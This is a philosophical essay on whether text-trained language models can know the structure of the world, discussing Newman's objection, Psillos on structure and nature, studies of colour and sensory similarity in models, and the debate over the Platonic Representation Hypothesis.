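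The comparison is helpful, but it relies on more than structure. A person who counts a pile knows which pile she is counting. Likewise, to say that a structure belongs to the causes of our perceptions, we have to pick out one relation as the cause of another, which brings us back to the causal reply. Roman Frigg adds that one thing can have several structures. Colours form a wheel when ordered by hue but a line when ordered by lightness, so they have no single structure.

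Votsis's argument works well for what a text-trained system learns about text. A system that finds a circle in the way people write about the months has discovered something about text that it could not have derived from any theorem. To conclude that the months themselves have this order, it also needs Russell's mirroring principle, which is unreliable for text because text contains fiction and error.

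Smithson's own reply starts from the no-miracles argument, which led many people to become structural realists. They believe that some relations both fit the structure of a successful theory and explain its success. Smithson's main example is a simple version of Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance, which predicts the height of pea plants from genes that nobody could observe. Newman's arbitrary relations could have the structure of the theory, but they would not explain why any plant was tall. Smithson therefore adds to the Ramsey sentence the claim that the no-miracles argument directly supports the structure in question.

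Someone could object that a theory's success is also evidence that there are enough unobservable things, and that the structure then follows trivially. Smithson replies that this reverses the order of reasoning. Astronomers found planets in particular places and concluded from this that there were eight. They did not first establish the number and then infer that the planets had some arrangement.

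This seems to describe correctly what structural realists believe, but it is only as strong as the no-miracles argument. A text-trained system can read about Poisson's bright spot, but it must treat the story as a report before using it as evidence. It could appeal to its own success at prediction instead of relying on reports, but it would then have to rule out the explanation that it succeeds because it has learned the structure of text.

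### Triviality and indeterminacy

Newman's objection is that purely structural knowledge is trivial, meaning it would be true of any world with enough things in it. Philosophers often conflate this with the worry that nothing settles which of several things a word or an internal state is about, which is a worry about indeterminacy. Ladyman, for example, said the basic problem is that structure cannot single out any relation in the world.

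A system's knowledge can be non-trivial and still leave it indeterminate what the system's states represent. Suppose the system knows, through the causal reply, that there are ten properties that cause people to write as they do and whose similarities form an evenly spaced wheel. This is not trivial, because it would be false if hues formed a line. But if every colour moved one place round the wheel, all 320 comparisons would still hold, so this structure doesn't determine whether a given state represents red or orange. Real colours are less symmetrical. Yellow is lighter than blue, for instance, and such differences could distinguish the colours, as the junctions distinguished stations on Carnap's railway map. Extra structure would not help, however, if the rival candidates shared it, and writers' beliefs about colours, which are the nearest causes of the strings, may have the same structure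 as the colours.

Smithson's reply leaves open which property fills a given role, as a structural realist would want. Chalmers accepts a more extreme version of this. In a detailed computer simulation of our world, pieces of data would have the same causal structure as lemons and trees. Chalmers argues that if we are in such a simulation, our beliefs about lemons are mostly true, but lemons are made of data. On this view, we can learn about the world from its causal structure without learning what has that structure.

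A system can also have determinate reference but only trivial knowledge. Suppose it has picked up ten colour words from people and knows only that they name ten different things. If externalists are right, its words still refer to the colours. The table shows how much each proposal helps a text-trained system with the two problems.

| Proposal | Does it avoid triviality? | Does it settle what the states are about? |
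|---|---|---|
| Observable relations (Cruse) | For order and number, but hardly for colour | No |
| Laws (Melia and Saatsi) | Yes, if the system has the concept of a law | No, since different properties could obey the same laws |
| Natural relations (Lewis) | Largely, but it may exclude likeness in hue | Partly, by favouring more natural candidates |
| Causal structure (Chalmers) | Yes, if the system has the concept of a cause | No, since beliefs or data could have the same structure |
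| Structure found by observation (Votsis) | For text, and for the world if text mirrors it | No |
| The no-miracles argument (Smithson) | Yes, if the argument works for text | No |
| Inherited reference | No | Yes for words, if externalism applies to models |
| Exploited correspondence (Williams) | Not by itself | Yes, if one correspondence explains the system's success better than its rivals do |

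Votsis thinks we have to live with indeterminacy. Following Quine, he argues that we can specify what a theory is about only by using other words, which need interpreting in turn. Observation and structure can reduce the number of unintended interpretations but cannot eliminate them all. If this is right, people are in the same position as text-trained systems, and indeterminacy is no reason to rank a system's knowledge below ours. Worrall would give up matching parts of a theory with parts of the world, and say only that the theory as a whole reflects reality. This may sound attractive for neural networks, where a single concept can involve many units, but Frigg and Votsis find it hard to see how a whole could reflect the world if none of its parts corresponded to anything.

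Finding that a model's internal states match the colours is nontrivial despite Newman's theorem. The theorem depends on our freedom to choose a relation after seeing the objects, whereas researchers who compare distances in activation space with judgements of hue fix both relations in advance. If the states for ten colours lay in a circle in random order, the chance that the order matched the colour wheel would be 1 in 181,440.

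Probes bring back some of that freedom. A layer has thousands of dimensions, so a simple probe trained on only ten points could almost always arrange them like the colours, whatever the points stood for. It therefore matters that Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on names they had not used to train them. A good result on new names is informative for researchers because they can compare the model's states with a real map. The model has no such map, so it has to rely on something like the concept of a cause to know that its structure belongs to anything beyond the text.

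## Whether structure can be separated from nature

Suppose a system does know which part of the world its structure belongs to. Epistemic structural realists hold that it still would not know the nature of the things there, and neither would anyone else. Some realists reply that there is nothing beyond structure to know. If they are right, structural realism places no limit on knowledge, and a system that read enough physics could know everything there is to know about electrons.

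### Psillos's objection

Psillos argued in a 1999 book that an entity's nature can't be separated from its structure. His central claim, quoted in Votsis (2012), *How Not to Be a Realist*, is that "to say what an entity is is to show how this entity is structured". To explain what an electron is, a physicist gives its mass, charge and spin and describes how it acts on other things. Psillos thinks a complete list of such properties and relations would leave nothing out. In his view, the idea of a nature behind them belongs with the medieval "forms" and "substances" that scientists gave up in the seventeenth century.

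On this account, a thing's nature and its structure form a continuum. A physicist who discovers that electrons have spin learns more about both. Psillos also argues that the two are equally knowable. An electron's properties help determine what it does, so if we can find out what it does, we should be able to find out its properties.

The philosopher David Papineau similarly concludes that restricting belief to structure is no restriction at all, because of how we learn about unobservable things. Even the most confident realist has no direct insight into the nature of an electron and knows about electrons only through theories.

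Psillos and Papineau also accept Newman's objection that structural realism gives us almost no knowledge of the unobservable world. Votsis points out that structural realism cannot both claim almost nothing and claim as much as ordinary realism. The two objections are compatible only if they form a dilemma, in which the pure version claims too little and any version that adds to it claims too much.

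### Where structural realists draw the line

If structure means abstract structure, it can be sharply distinguished from nature. Frigg and Votsis suggest identifying a relation's structure with the list of cases in which it holds and its nature with its meaning, and there is no continuum between a list and a meaning. They also suggest that we might know structure better than nature because scientists have often abandoned the meanings of theoretical terms while largely keeping the lists. This reply is only as strong as the argument from the history of science.

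Votsis gives an example from physics. Coulomb's law for the force between two electric charges and Newton's law for the force between two masses have the same form:

F = k q₁q₂ / r²

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here r is the distance between the two bodies, and k and G are constants. Psillos's complete description of an electron would use the words "charge" and "mass" with their usual meanings, so it would give more than abstract structure. Votsis thinks we can tell the laws apart without knowing what charge is in itself, because we measure mass with a balance and charge with an electrometer. A text-trained system has neither instrument, so it would have to rely on further structure, such as the fact that like charges repel while masses only attract.

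In reply to the argument about what electrons do, Votsis imagines a woman who knows that she was mugged but not that the mugger did it because he was evil. Someone can therefore know about an effect without knowing a property that was necessary for it. The analogy supports this point, but it is limited because the victim could later learn about the mugger's character, whereas structural realists think that nobody could ever learn the nature of charge.

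Votsis also challenges ordinary realists to name one nonstructural part of an abandoned theory that was essential to the theory's success and survived into later theories. It must also be impossible to replace the part with something that has the same structure. This last condition makes the challenge unfair, because a theory's Ramsey sentence makes the same predictions as the theory, so a structural replacement will always be available.

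Frigg and Votsis think that talk of natures is a distraction because nobody has made clear what a nature is. It is more useful to ask what someone knows beyond abstract structure. With charge, she might know what the word means or how to measure it. She might also, in principle, know some inner quality that charge has apart from its effects. Psillos is most convincing about this last possibility, since nobody can say what such a quality would be like.

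Even so, some philosophers think there must be a distinction between structure and nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Frank Jackson's view that "we know next to nothing about the intrinsic nature of the world", because science describes only how things affect one another. Jackson accepts that we could avoid this conclusion by identifying a thing's nature with its relations, but he finds it mysterious what would then stand in those relations. Peter Unger proposed that the non-structural parts of reality are the qualities of experience. This makes colour a good test of the distinction, since people who can see red seem to know exactly what a structural description leaves out.

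### Four hues on a circle

Imagine that the only colours are red, yellow, green and blue, equally spaced around a circle in that order. Each is one step from its neighbours and two steps from the colour opposite. We can map this circle onto itself without changing any distances. Red can go to any of the four places. Yellow must then go to one of the two places next to red, which fixes where green and blue go. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 mappings, of which four turn the circle (counting no turn as one) and four flip it over. Since red can go to any place, the distances do not determine which place is red.

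Colours also differ in lightness, which removes the symmetry:

1. Suppose that yellow is the lightest of the four. A mapping that preserves this must leave yellow in its place, and so also blue, which is opposite. Red and green can either stay or swap, so two mappings remain.
2. Suppose that green is also lighter than red, and blue is the darkest. Swapping red and green would now put the darker colour in the lighter one's place. Only one mapping remains, and it leaves every colour where it was.

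Yellow is the lightest colour, and red can now be uniquely described as the darker of yellow's two neighbours. This makes it harder for someone to see red and green swapped without anyone noticing. Someone who saw cherries as other people see leaves, and leaves as other people see cherries, would find the cherries lighter than the leaves. Other people would find the opposite, so a conversation could reveal the difference.

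But the description does not specify what red is. Suppose four people of different heights sit at a round table, with the tallest in yellow's place, the shortest opposite in blue's place, and the taller of the other two in green's place. The people then have the same structure as the colours, with the shorter of the tallest person's neighbours in red's place. Without the symmetry, we cannot rearrange the colours among themselves, but Newman's theorem implies that we can still replace all of them with other things. We could even replace them with four experiences that no human has ever had, provided they formed the same pattern. Someone who had those experiences instead of ours would agree with us about every comparison between colours.

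Psillos could reply that the people at the table fit the description only because it does not mention colour. If it specified hues and how light they look, it would exclude the people. A learner who understood that fuller description would know much more than abstract structure, but she still might not know how red looks or be able to tell which objects in front of her were red.

### Colour words in earlier models

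*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested how much three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, had learned about the structure of colour from text. For each of 18 common English colour words, the researchers averaged each model's internal states over 366 sentences such as "the skirt is red". They then compared the similarities among these averages with the similarities among the colours in CIELAB, a system in which distances between colours approximate how different they look.

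The best layer of BERT had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the colours. This was better than chance, and randomly reassigning the colours to the words removed the correlation. But static word vectors scored 0.23, so BERT's more complicated processing added very little on this measure. Yildirim and Paul called the result underwhelming, because colours have a simple structure and people presumably write about them a great deal. They expected larger models to do better.

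Abdou and colleagues obtained higher scores with a probe that predicted the positions of 330 colour samples. The score was the share of the variation that the probe explained, minus the share it explained with the colours shuffled. BERT scored up to 0.76, and simple word counts scored 0.71. The researchers represented each sample by averaging a model's states for the words that 51 people used to name it. People tend to give the same names to samples that look alike, so the probe might have done well even if each word's state had been random. The lower correlations are therefore better evidence about the models themselves.

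They also found that colour words fitted perception less well if they often appeared in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" and "Black Death", and better if they described many different kinds of thing. We would expect this if the models were learning how people use colour words, which depends on how things look only part of the time.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick tested whether a model could use a few examples to connect the structure it had learned with colours. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the names of about 60 colours with their codes for red, green and blue light. Most of these colours came from one region, such as shades of red. The model then had to name colours from other regions.

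GPT-3 could have memorised the usual codes, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole set of colours. Each name now went with the wrong code, but the relations among the colours stayed the same. A person told that east is north can use the same kind of relation to infer that west is south. In another condition, they assigned the names to codes at random, which also destroyed the relations. GPT-3 named 23 percent of the colours correctly with the real codes, 21 percent with the rotated ones and 11 percent with the random ones.

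The small difference between the real and rotated codes suggests that GPT-3 relied on relations instead of memory. It also illustrates the limit of structure, since the model used whichever assignment the examples gave it. But the scoring counted "red" as a correct answer for "deep tuscan red", so a model could earn points by naming the nearest basic colour in the examples. Patel and Pavlick report lower scores but the same pattern when they required the exact name.

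### Sounds, tastes and colours

Later models did much better when researchers asked them to judge similarity directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds or tastes were. They described colours by code, musical notes by frequency and tastes by name, such as "quinine", and included three human ratings in each prompt as examples. The table shows the highest correlation with human judgements for each kind of experience.

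| What the models compared | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The lower scores do not always mean the models did worse than people. For consonants, two halves of the human data correlated at only 0.46. For pitch, the correlation was 0.90, so GPT-4 was about as close to the human average as people were to one another. Marjieh and colleagues had collected the human data for pitch and consonants themselves, and it was not in the models' training data.

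When GPT-4's ratings of how similar colours are were mapped, the colours formed the familiar wheel. The ratings for pitch formed a spiral, because the models, like people, judged notes an octave apart to be especially similar. GPT-4 explained its ratings by mentioning octaves and frequency ratios. A model could have learned these from books about music, so such close agreement with people does not require anything like hearing.

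GPT-4 improved on the other models by about as much for pitch (0.16) as for colour (0.15). Its training had included images, which might explain the improvement for colour, but images contain no sounds, so Marjieh and colleagues suggest that richer text was responsible. They also asked the models to name the same colour codes in English and in Russian, which has separate everyday words for darker and lighter blue. GPT-4 used the two Russian words for different groups of shades, roughly as Russian speakers do. The model had learned some of the boundaries people draw between colours, which differ between languages.

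A later study, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), examined which senses people associate with words, rather than how similar two sensations are. It compared human ratings with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All except GPT-3.5 came close to the human ratings, but every model differed from people more than people differed from one another. GPT-4 was closer to the human ratings than the newer GPT-4o. These ratings test whether a model has learned that people mainly hear thunder and taste honey, which it can do without hearing or tasting anything.

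### Matching colours without labels

Two sets of ratings can be highly correlated and still match poorly. For example, they may agree that reds are unlike blues but disagree about every comparison within the reds. In the usual comparison, researchers also know in advance which colour in one set corresponds to which in the other. The example of the four hues suggests a stricter test, in which researchers would have to identify red from the pattern alone.

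In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) carried out this test with 93 colours. They had ratings of how different pairs of these colours looked from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from their codes. An algorithm then searched for the best matching between two sets of ratings without knowing which colours they referred to. Roughly, it looked for the matching m that made this sum smallest:

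Σ [D(i, j) − D′(m(i), m(j))]²

D(i, j) is how different colours i and j are in one set of ratings, and D′ is how different the colours matched with them are in the other. (The actual method also allows partial matches, in which a colour is divided among several others.)

Suppose, for example, that four hues are spaced unevenly around a circle, with gaps of 60 degrees from red to yellow, 80 from yellow to green, 100 from green to blue and 120 from blue back to red. Red and green are then 140 degrees apart, and yellow and blue are 180. If we match each colour with itself, the sum of the squared differences is zero. If we move each colour one place round, the squared differences for the six pairs are 400, 400, 400, 3,600, 1,600 and 1,600, which add up to 8,000. The algorithm can therefore find the right matching without labels. If the gaps were equal, all eight rotations and reflections would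 give zero, and the algorithm could not choose among them.

The table shows how well each set of ratings matched the ratings of people with typical colour vision. RGB and LAB are formulas that use the codes of two colours to calculate how different the colours are.

| Compared with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
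| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Guessing would match one colour on average. GPT-4 matched 85, although its correlation was only slightly higher than the LAB formula's. GPT-4 cannot simply have been applying either formula, since both did badly on the stricter test. The result also indicates that human colours are uneven enough for their pattern to identify nearly all of them, as lightness identified the four hues.

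GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, however, and Kawakita and colleagues leave open whether the images contributed to its success. The text-only GPT-3.5 matched just 11 colours, though its mistakes were often near misses. GPT-4 was also larger and better in other ways, so the comparison does not settle how much the images helped. A version of GPT-4 given patches of colour did slightly worse than the one given colour codes.

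The most useful comparison is with the people with colour blindness, whose ratings matched those of typical viewers for only 7 colours, far fewer than GPT-4's did. Yet these people see colours, and nothing in the study suggests that GPT-4 has any experience at all. A close match in structure therefore indicates that a system makes the same comparisons as we do, but it is a poor guide to whether the system has experiences like ours.

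### People who have never seen colour

Studying people blind from birth is another way to test what someone can learn about colour from language. Abdou and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that such people can have coherent knowledge of colours, which John Locke and David Hume thought impossible. Armin Saysani and colleagues found in 2018 that people blind from birth had a good understanding of which colours are similar, and Judy Sein Kim and colleagues found in 2020 that they had a good understanding of the colours of objects.

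A blind person could learn a lot about colour by talking to sighted people. She could learn that orange is between red and yellow, that two ripe lemons will probably be the same colour while two cars may not, and that a driver should stop at a red light. She could use this knowledge to plan, explain and correct other people's mistakes. It seems to be knowledge about colour, not just about words.

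If so, the fact that a language model has never seen colour is not enough reason to deny that it knows about colour. But the comparison does not establish that models do know, because blind people have much that models lack. They can feel that a lemon is ripe, feel the warmth of sunlight and ask a friend about the shirt they are holding. They also know what it is to have a sensation, so they can understand seeing as another way of having one. A text-trained system may have no experiences to compare with seeing.

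### What a model lacks

A text-trained system cannot look at a tomato and recognise that it is red, but this gap may be easy to fill. Some blind people sort their clothes with a device that speaks the names of colours. A light sensor that wrote out colour codes would let a language model identify red things in the same way, using what it had already learned from text. If the sensor used an unfamiliar code but also reported how similar the colours looked to people, the model could in principle work out which code meant red, as the algorithm did with the 93 colours. Recognising red requires the right kind of input, but not necessarily any further understanding of what red is.

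The experience of red is harder to supply. The blind person with the device still does not know how red looks, and adding a sensor to a model gives us no reason to think the model knows either. As with the taste of lemons, not knowing how red looks is a gap in the model's knowledge of tomatoes themselves on the direct version of structural realism but not on the indirect one.

Even on the indirect version, the model's knowledge of the world seems incomplete, because people are part of the world and how red looks to them seems to be a fact about them. One can avoid this conclusion by arguing, as David Lewis did, that someone who sees red for the first time gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise it but does not learn a new fact. A model might then lack some of these abilities without being ignorant of any fact.

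None of this helps structural realists show that electrons have hidden natures. People who have seen red are acquainted with how it looks, which makes its look a plausible example of something that structure leaves out. Nobody is acquainted with an inner quality of charge, so there is no similar reason to believe that one exists. If Psillos is right that it doesn't, there is nothing for physicists or text-trained systems to miss, and if he is wrong, both are equally ignorant of it.

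## Whether success and continuity across models support realism

Structural realists need a reason to think that physics has the structure right, whether or not electrons have a nature beyond their structure. Worrall gave two reasons: theories like Fresnel's predicted too well for it to be luck, and their equations survived when physicists replaced the theories. Language models also predict well, and developers replace them far more often than physicists replace theories. If newer models keep some of the structure of older ones, one could argue in the same way that the world has that structure.

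### Worrall's argument applied to models

We can adapt the premises that Frigg and Votsis give for theories:

1. Only two elements survive when a new model replaces an old one: the relations among internal states, and the links between those states and tokens.
2. The relations capture the structure of whatever the training text is about.
3. An element that survives is probably right, since that would explain why both models predict so well.
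4. An element that does not survive is probably wrong.

| | Theories of light | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Fresnel's theory predicted the bright spot | Models predict new text |
| Replacement | Maxwell's theory replaced Fresnel's | GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 |
| What disappeared | The ether | The coordinates of points in activation space |
| What survived | Fresnel's equations | Perhaps the relations among the points |

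Coordinates differ even between models that work equally well. Suppose one model puts "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "bus" at (−1, 0). Another, trained from different random weights, puts them at (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). The second arrangement is the first one turned through 90 degrees, so "cat" is still about 0.63 from "dog" and 2 from "bus". *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) follows earlier research in holding that real models also have different coordinates but consistent distances. Other studies have found the distances to be less consistent.

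The fourth premise fails for coordinates. A model's coordinates can't be wrong in the way Fresnel was wrong about the ether, just as a temperature isn't wrong because it is in Fahrenheit. Worrall had to explain how a mistaken theory could succeed, but a change of coordinates between models needs no such explanation. The argument is left with only the match in relations across models.

In one respect, this agreement is better evidence than continuity in physics. Physicists try to recover the successful results of old theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Niels Bohr made this an explicit principle for quantum mechanics. The structure might therefore survive because physicists insist on keeping it. Stemeroff (2022) quotes Psillos's phrase for this possibility, that retention is "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Developers who train a new model from random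 weights do not require its internal states to match those of the old one, so any match needs another explanation.

### Success and selection

The no-miracles argument doesn't need continuity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts it to neural networks to ease doubt that a network's internal states are about features of the world. If they weren't, the argument goes, the network's success would be astonishing.

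Bas van Fraassen, the philosopher who proposed constructive empiricism, replied to the original argument in 1980 that success is no miracle. We needn't suppose that mice run from cats because they recognise them as enemies, since mice that didn't run left no descendants. Similarly, scientists drop theories that predict badly, so the theories we still have predict well, whether or not they are true.

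This reply fits models even better than theories, because training adjusts a model's weights to improve prediction. Realists usually answer that selection explains why we have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. If a school admits only violinists, its admissions policy explains why all the pupils play, but not how any of them learned. Likewise, something about a model's weights must explain why they still work on new text. But the explanation may only be that the new text has the same patterns as the old. A sceptic can therefore accept the no-miracles argument and conclude only that the model has the structure of text right.

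One objection to the original argument was that nobody knows what share of all theories are true. Models have an advantage over theories here, because researchers could train many networks on text about invented worlds whose layout they know, and count how many of the good predictors have internal states that match that layout.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim that models agree. They hypothesise that neural networks with different training data and goals "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things. Images and sentences are the shadows, and models are supposed to recover the reality behind them. Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that science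 is converging on the truth.

They measured agreement between a vision model and a language model by comparing neighbours. For a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption, they would find the ten photographs that the vision model represents most similarly to the lighthouse photograph, and the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to its caption. If two of those captions belong to two of those photographs, the pair scores 0.2. The overall score is the average over all pairs.

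Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely on pictures and captions from Wikipedia. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

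They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer internal arrangements work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best arrangement, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world, which consists of a series of events that we can observe through images, sentences or other means. A learner has to distinguish observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The best learner of this kind gives observations a and b the following similarity, up to a constant:

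K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that events a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If lightning and thunder each occur in 1 percent of periods, and both occur in 0.5 percent, the ratio P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. For unrelated events the ratio is 1, so the similarity, which is its logarithm, is zero.

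If every event produced exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events shared either, the probabilities would be the same for images, sentences and events, so a vision learner and a language learner would arrive at the same similarities. Real captions don't meet this condition, since "a car drove past" fits cars of every colour. Huh and colleagues accept this, and add that a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in an image. They found that longer captions, which leave out less, increased agreement.

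*Reality and Practice* accepts that models converge but argues that appealing to Plato adds nothing to the mathematics, which concerns only relations and yields a statistic about what occurs together. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it proposes instead that models converge on the way people currently use words and images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that events are not representations, so representations can't converge on them. Huh and colleagues could answer that models converge on a representation of how events occur together.

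A structural realist wouldn't mind that the result concerns only relations. The one-to-one condition is a more serious difficulty, because it makes the structure of text identical to the structure of the world. We therefore can't use the proof to decide which of the two a model has learned.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the relations within one model are enough to translate its states into another's. They used embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single point for purposes such as search. Their program, vec2vec, received one model's points for a million short passages and another model's points for a million different ones.

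The program learned a translation that met several requirements. Translated points had to look like real points from the other model, translating a point there and back had to return roughly the original, and the translation had to preserve similarities between passages. In one test on a pair of models, dropping any of the main requirements reduced accuracy to zero.

Jha and colleagues then translated the point for a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 points in the other model belonged to the same passage. It did in 82 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the pair of models. For GTE and GTR, the figure was 91 percent, compared with practically zero without translation. The method uses the same idea as matching 93 colours without labels, but on a much larger scale. The result is good evidence that text models can share a detailed structure even when their coordinates are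 unrelated.

Some pairs of models also shared their coordinates. Among the three models built on BERT, points could be matched to the right passage at least 99 percent of the time even without translation, most likely because the models had started from similar weights. Translation was less reliable outside its training data, with accuracy on medical records ranging from 1 to 100 percent. Accuracy with CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, ranged from 0 to 72 percent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

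Their version of the hypothesis covers only models with the same training goal and the same kind of data. All the models in the main test had learned from text, so we would expect this success if they had learned the structure of text.

### What the 2026 tests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can appear more alike by chance. When there are many more dimensions than examples, even unrelated sets of points get a positive score on some measures. The comparison included models with 8,192 dimensions but only 1,024 captioned pictures. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers to compare, which tends to raise the best score by chance.

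Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions and seeing how high the scores went. If shuffled captions rarely scored above 0.4, for example, a real score of 0.7 would become (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. CKA compares the overall arrangement of points. After the correction, its correlation with how good the language models were fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances.

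Two sets of points can have the same nearest neighbours but very different distances between them. If three towns are at 0, 1 and 3 on one line, and at 0, 1 and 30 on another, each town has the same nearest neighbour on both lines, but the last town is much farther from the others on the second.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the nearest neighbours match in detail across vision and language models. With only 1,024 examples, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. With millions of examples, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million examples, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of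 language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large collections.

Agreement between vision and language did remain stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the two kinds of model share broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that agreement with vision stopped rising among recent models that were better at reasoning, though it still rose somewhat with skill at predicting text. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

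Part of this dispute is about how to measure similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but notes that different measures give inconsistent results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures Gröger and colleagues contrasted differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they are local or global.

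In the most recent reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. For the first LLaMA models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that it remains open whether overall arrangements converge. They also attribute the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection. The fall still matters despite this explanation, because two models of the same kind kept much more of their agreement at the same scale.

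### Why models might agree

Shared training text is the most obvious explanation for agreement among language models. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ranked the similarities within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Over all the pictures, language and vision models agreed only 51 to 58 percent as much as vision models agreed with one another. Some of the structure that persists across language models therefore seems to come from learning from language. It could still be structure in the world, since a car's make is as real as its pose, but its persistence doesn't establish that.

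Models may also agree because their designs are similar. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) links this explanation to "structural idealism", the view that people impose structures on experience instead of discovering them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models had a CKA score, which measures the similarity of internal representations, of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. It concludes that the agreement left after training comes from shared design and the statistics of shared data, and is not evidence of a common model of reality.

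That conclusion goes too far, because untrained models could be similar for one reason and trained models for another. Two blank sheets of paper are more alike than two maps of France, but the maps may be alike because they both depict France. It is harder for a realist to explain another finding from the same study, that agreement was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. If models agreed because they had the right structure, and succeeded for the same reason, we would expect more agreement where they succeed.

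The training goal matters too. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simple theoretical case, two learners with the same data and different goals can agree on which pairs of things are farther apart but disagree on the distances, so the distances depend partly on the goal. Most language models learn to predict the next token, and this shared goal could make them look more alike than the data alone would.

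### Objections to Worrall, carried over

Psillos objected that more than structure survived from Fresnel to Maxwell, including the conservation of energy. Much more than the relations among internal states also survives from one language model to the next. Developers reuse training text and network designs, and they sometimes train new models on the output of old ones. Psillos thinks we should believe the parts of Fresnel's theory that survived and helped it succeed. For language models, however, survival and usefulness together are not enough for truth. Developers keep using neural networks, and the design certainly helps models succeed, but nobody would conclude from this that the world is built like a neural network.

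The second objection is that preserved equations predict nothing until somebody interprets them. An arrangement of points also predicts nothing until something turns it into tokens. Jha and colleagues could extract information from the points for private emails, in up to 80 percent of cases for some pairs of models, only because they had translated the points into the space of a model they could use. The output was more text. The interpretation preserved across models links internal states to strings, so unless the strings already refer to things, a user has to connect them to the world.

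Michael Redhead questioned whether structure really stays the same through a change as deep as the one from classical to quantum mechanics. Language models have also changed deeply. Older word vectors had one point for "bank", while later models produce a different state for it in each sentence, so we can't match the points one to one. Even where we can, "the same structure" could mean the same neighbours, the same order of distances or the same distances. Shi and colleagues arrange such criteria by strength, and two models can meet a weak one but fail a stronger one. Worrall would accept approximate survival, but a realist has to specify which relations must survive and how closely.

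Some continuity in science is also coarse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Antoine Lavoisier replaced this theory with one based on oxygen. Both theories grouped burning with breathing and with the changes in metals heated in air, and treated smelting as the reverse process. If this shared grouping is enough to support structural realism, the broad categories that language and vision models share may be enough too. But the resulting realism would be much weaker than realism based on Fresnel's equations, which survived unchanged.

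### Convergence that would favour the world

Agreement between models is better evidence about the world when the models have little else in common. Language and vision models share less than two language models do, so their agreement on broad categories is some evidence against the view that text and the world have different structures. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and may have sorted things in the same way for both. A better test would compare a language model with a network trained on measurements that nobody chose for being interesting, such as continuous radar scans of a whole country. Suppose both put a village in the same place, even though hundreds of websites had copied a wrong location for it. Neither shared text nor writers' habits could explain the agreement, because the radar network wasn't trained on text.

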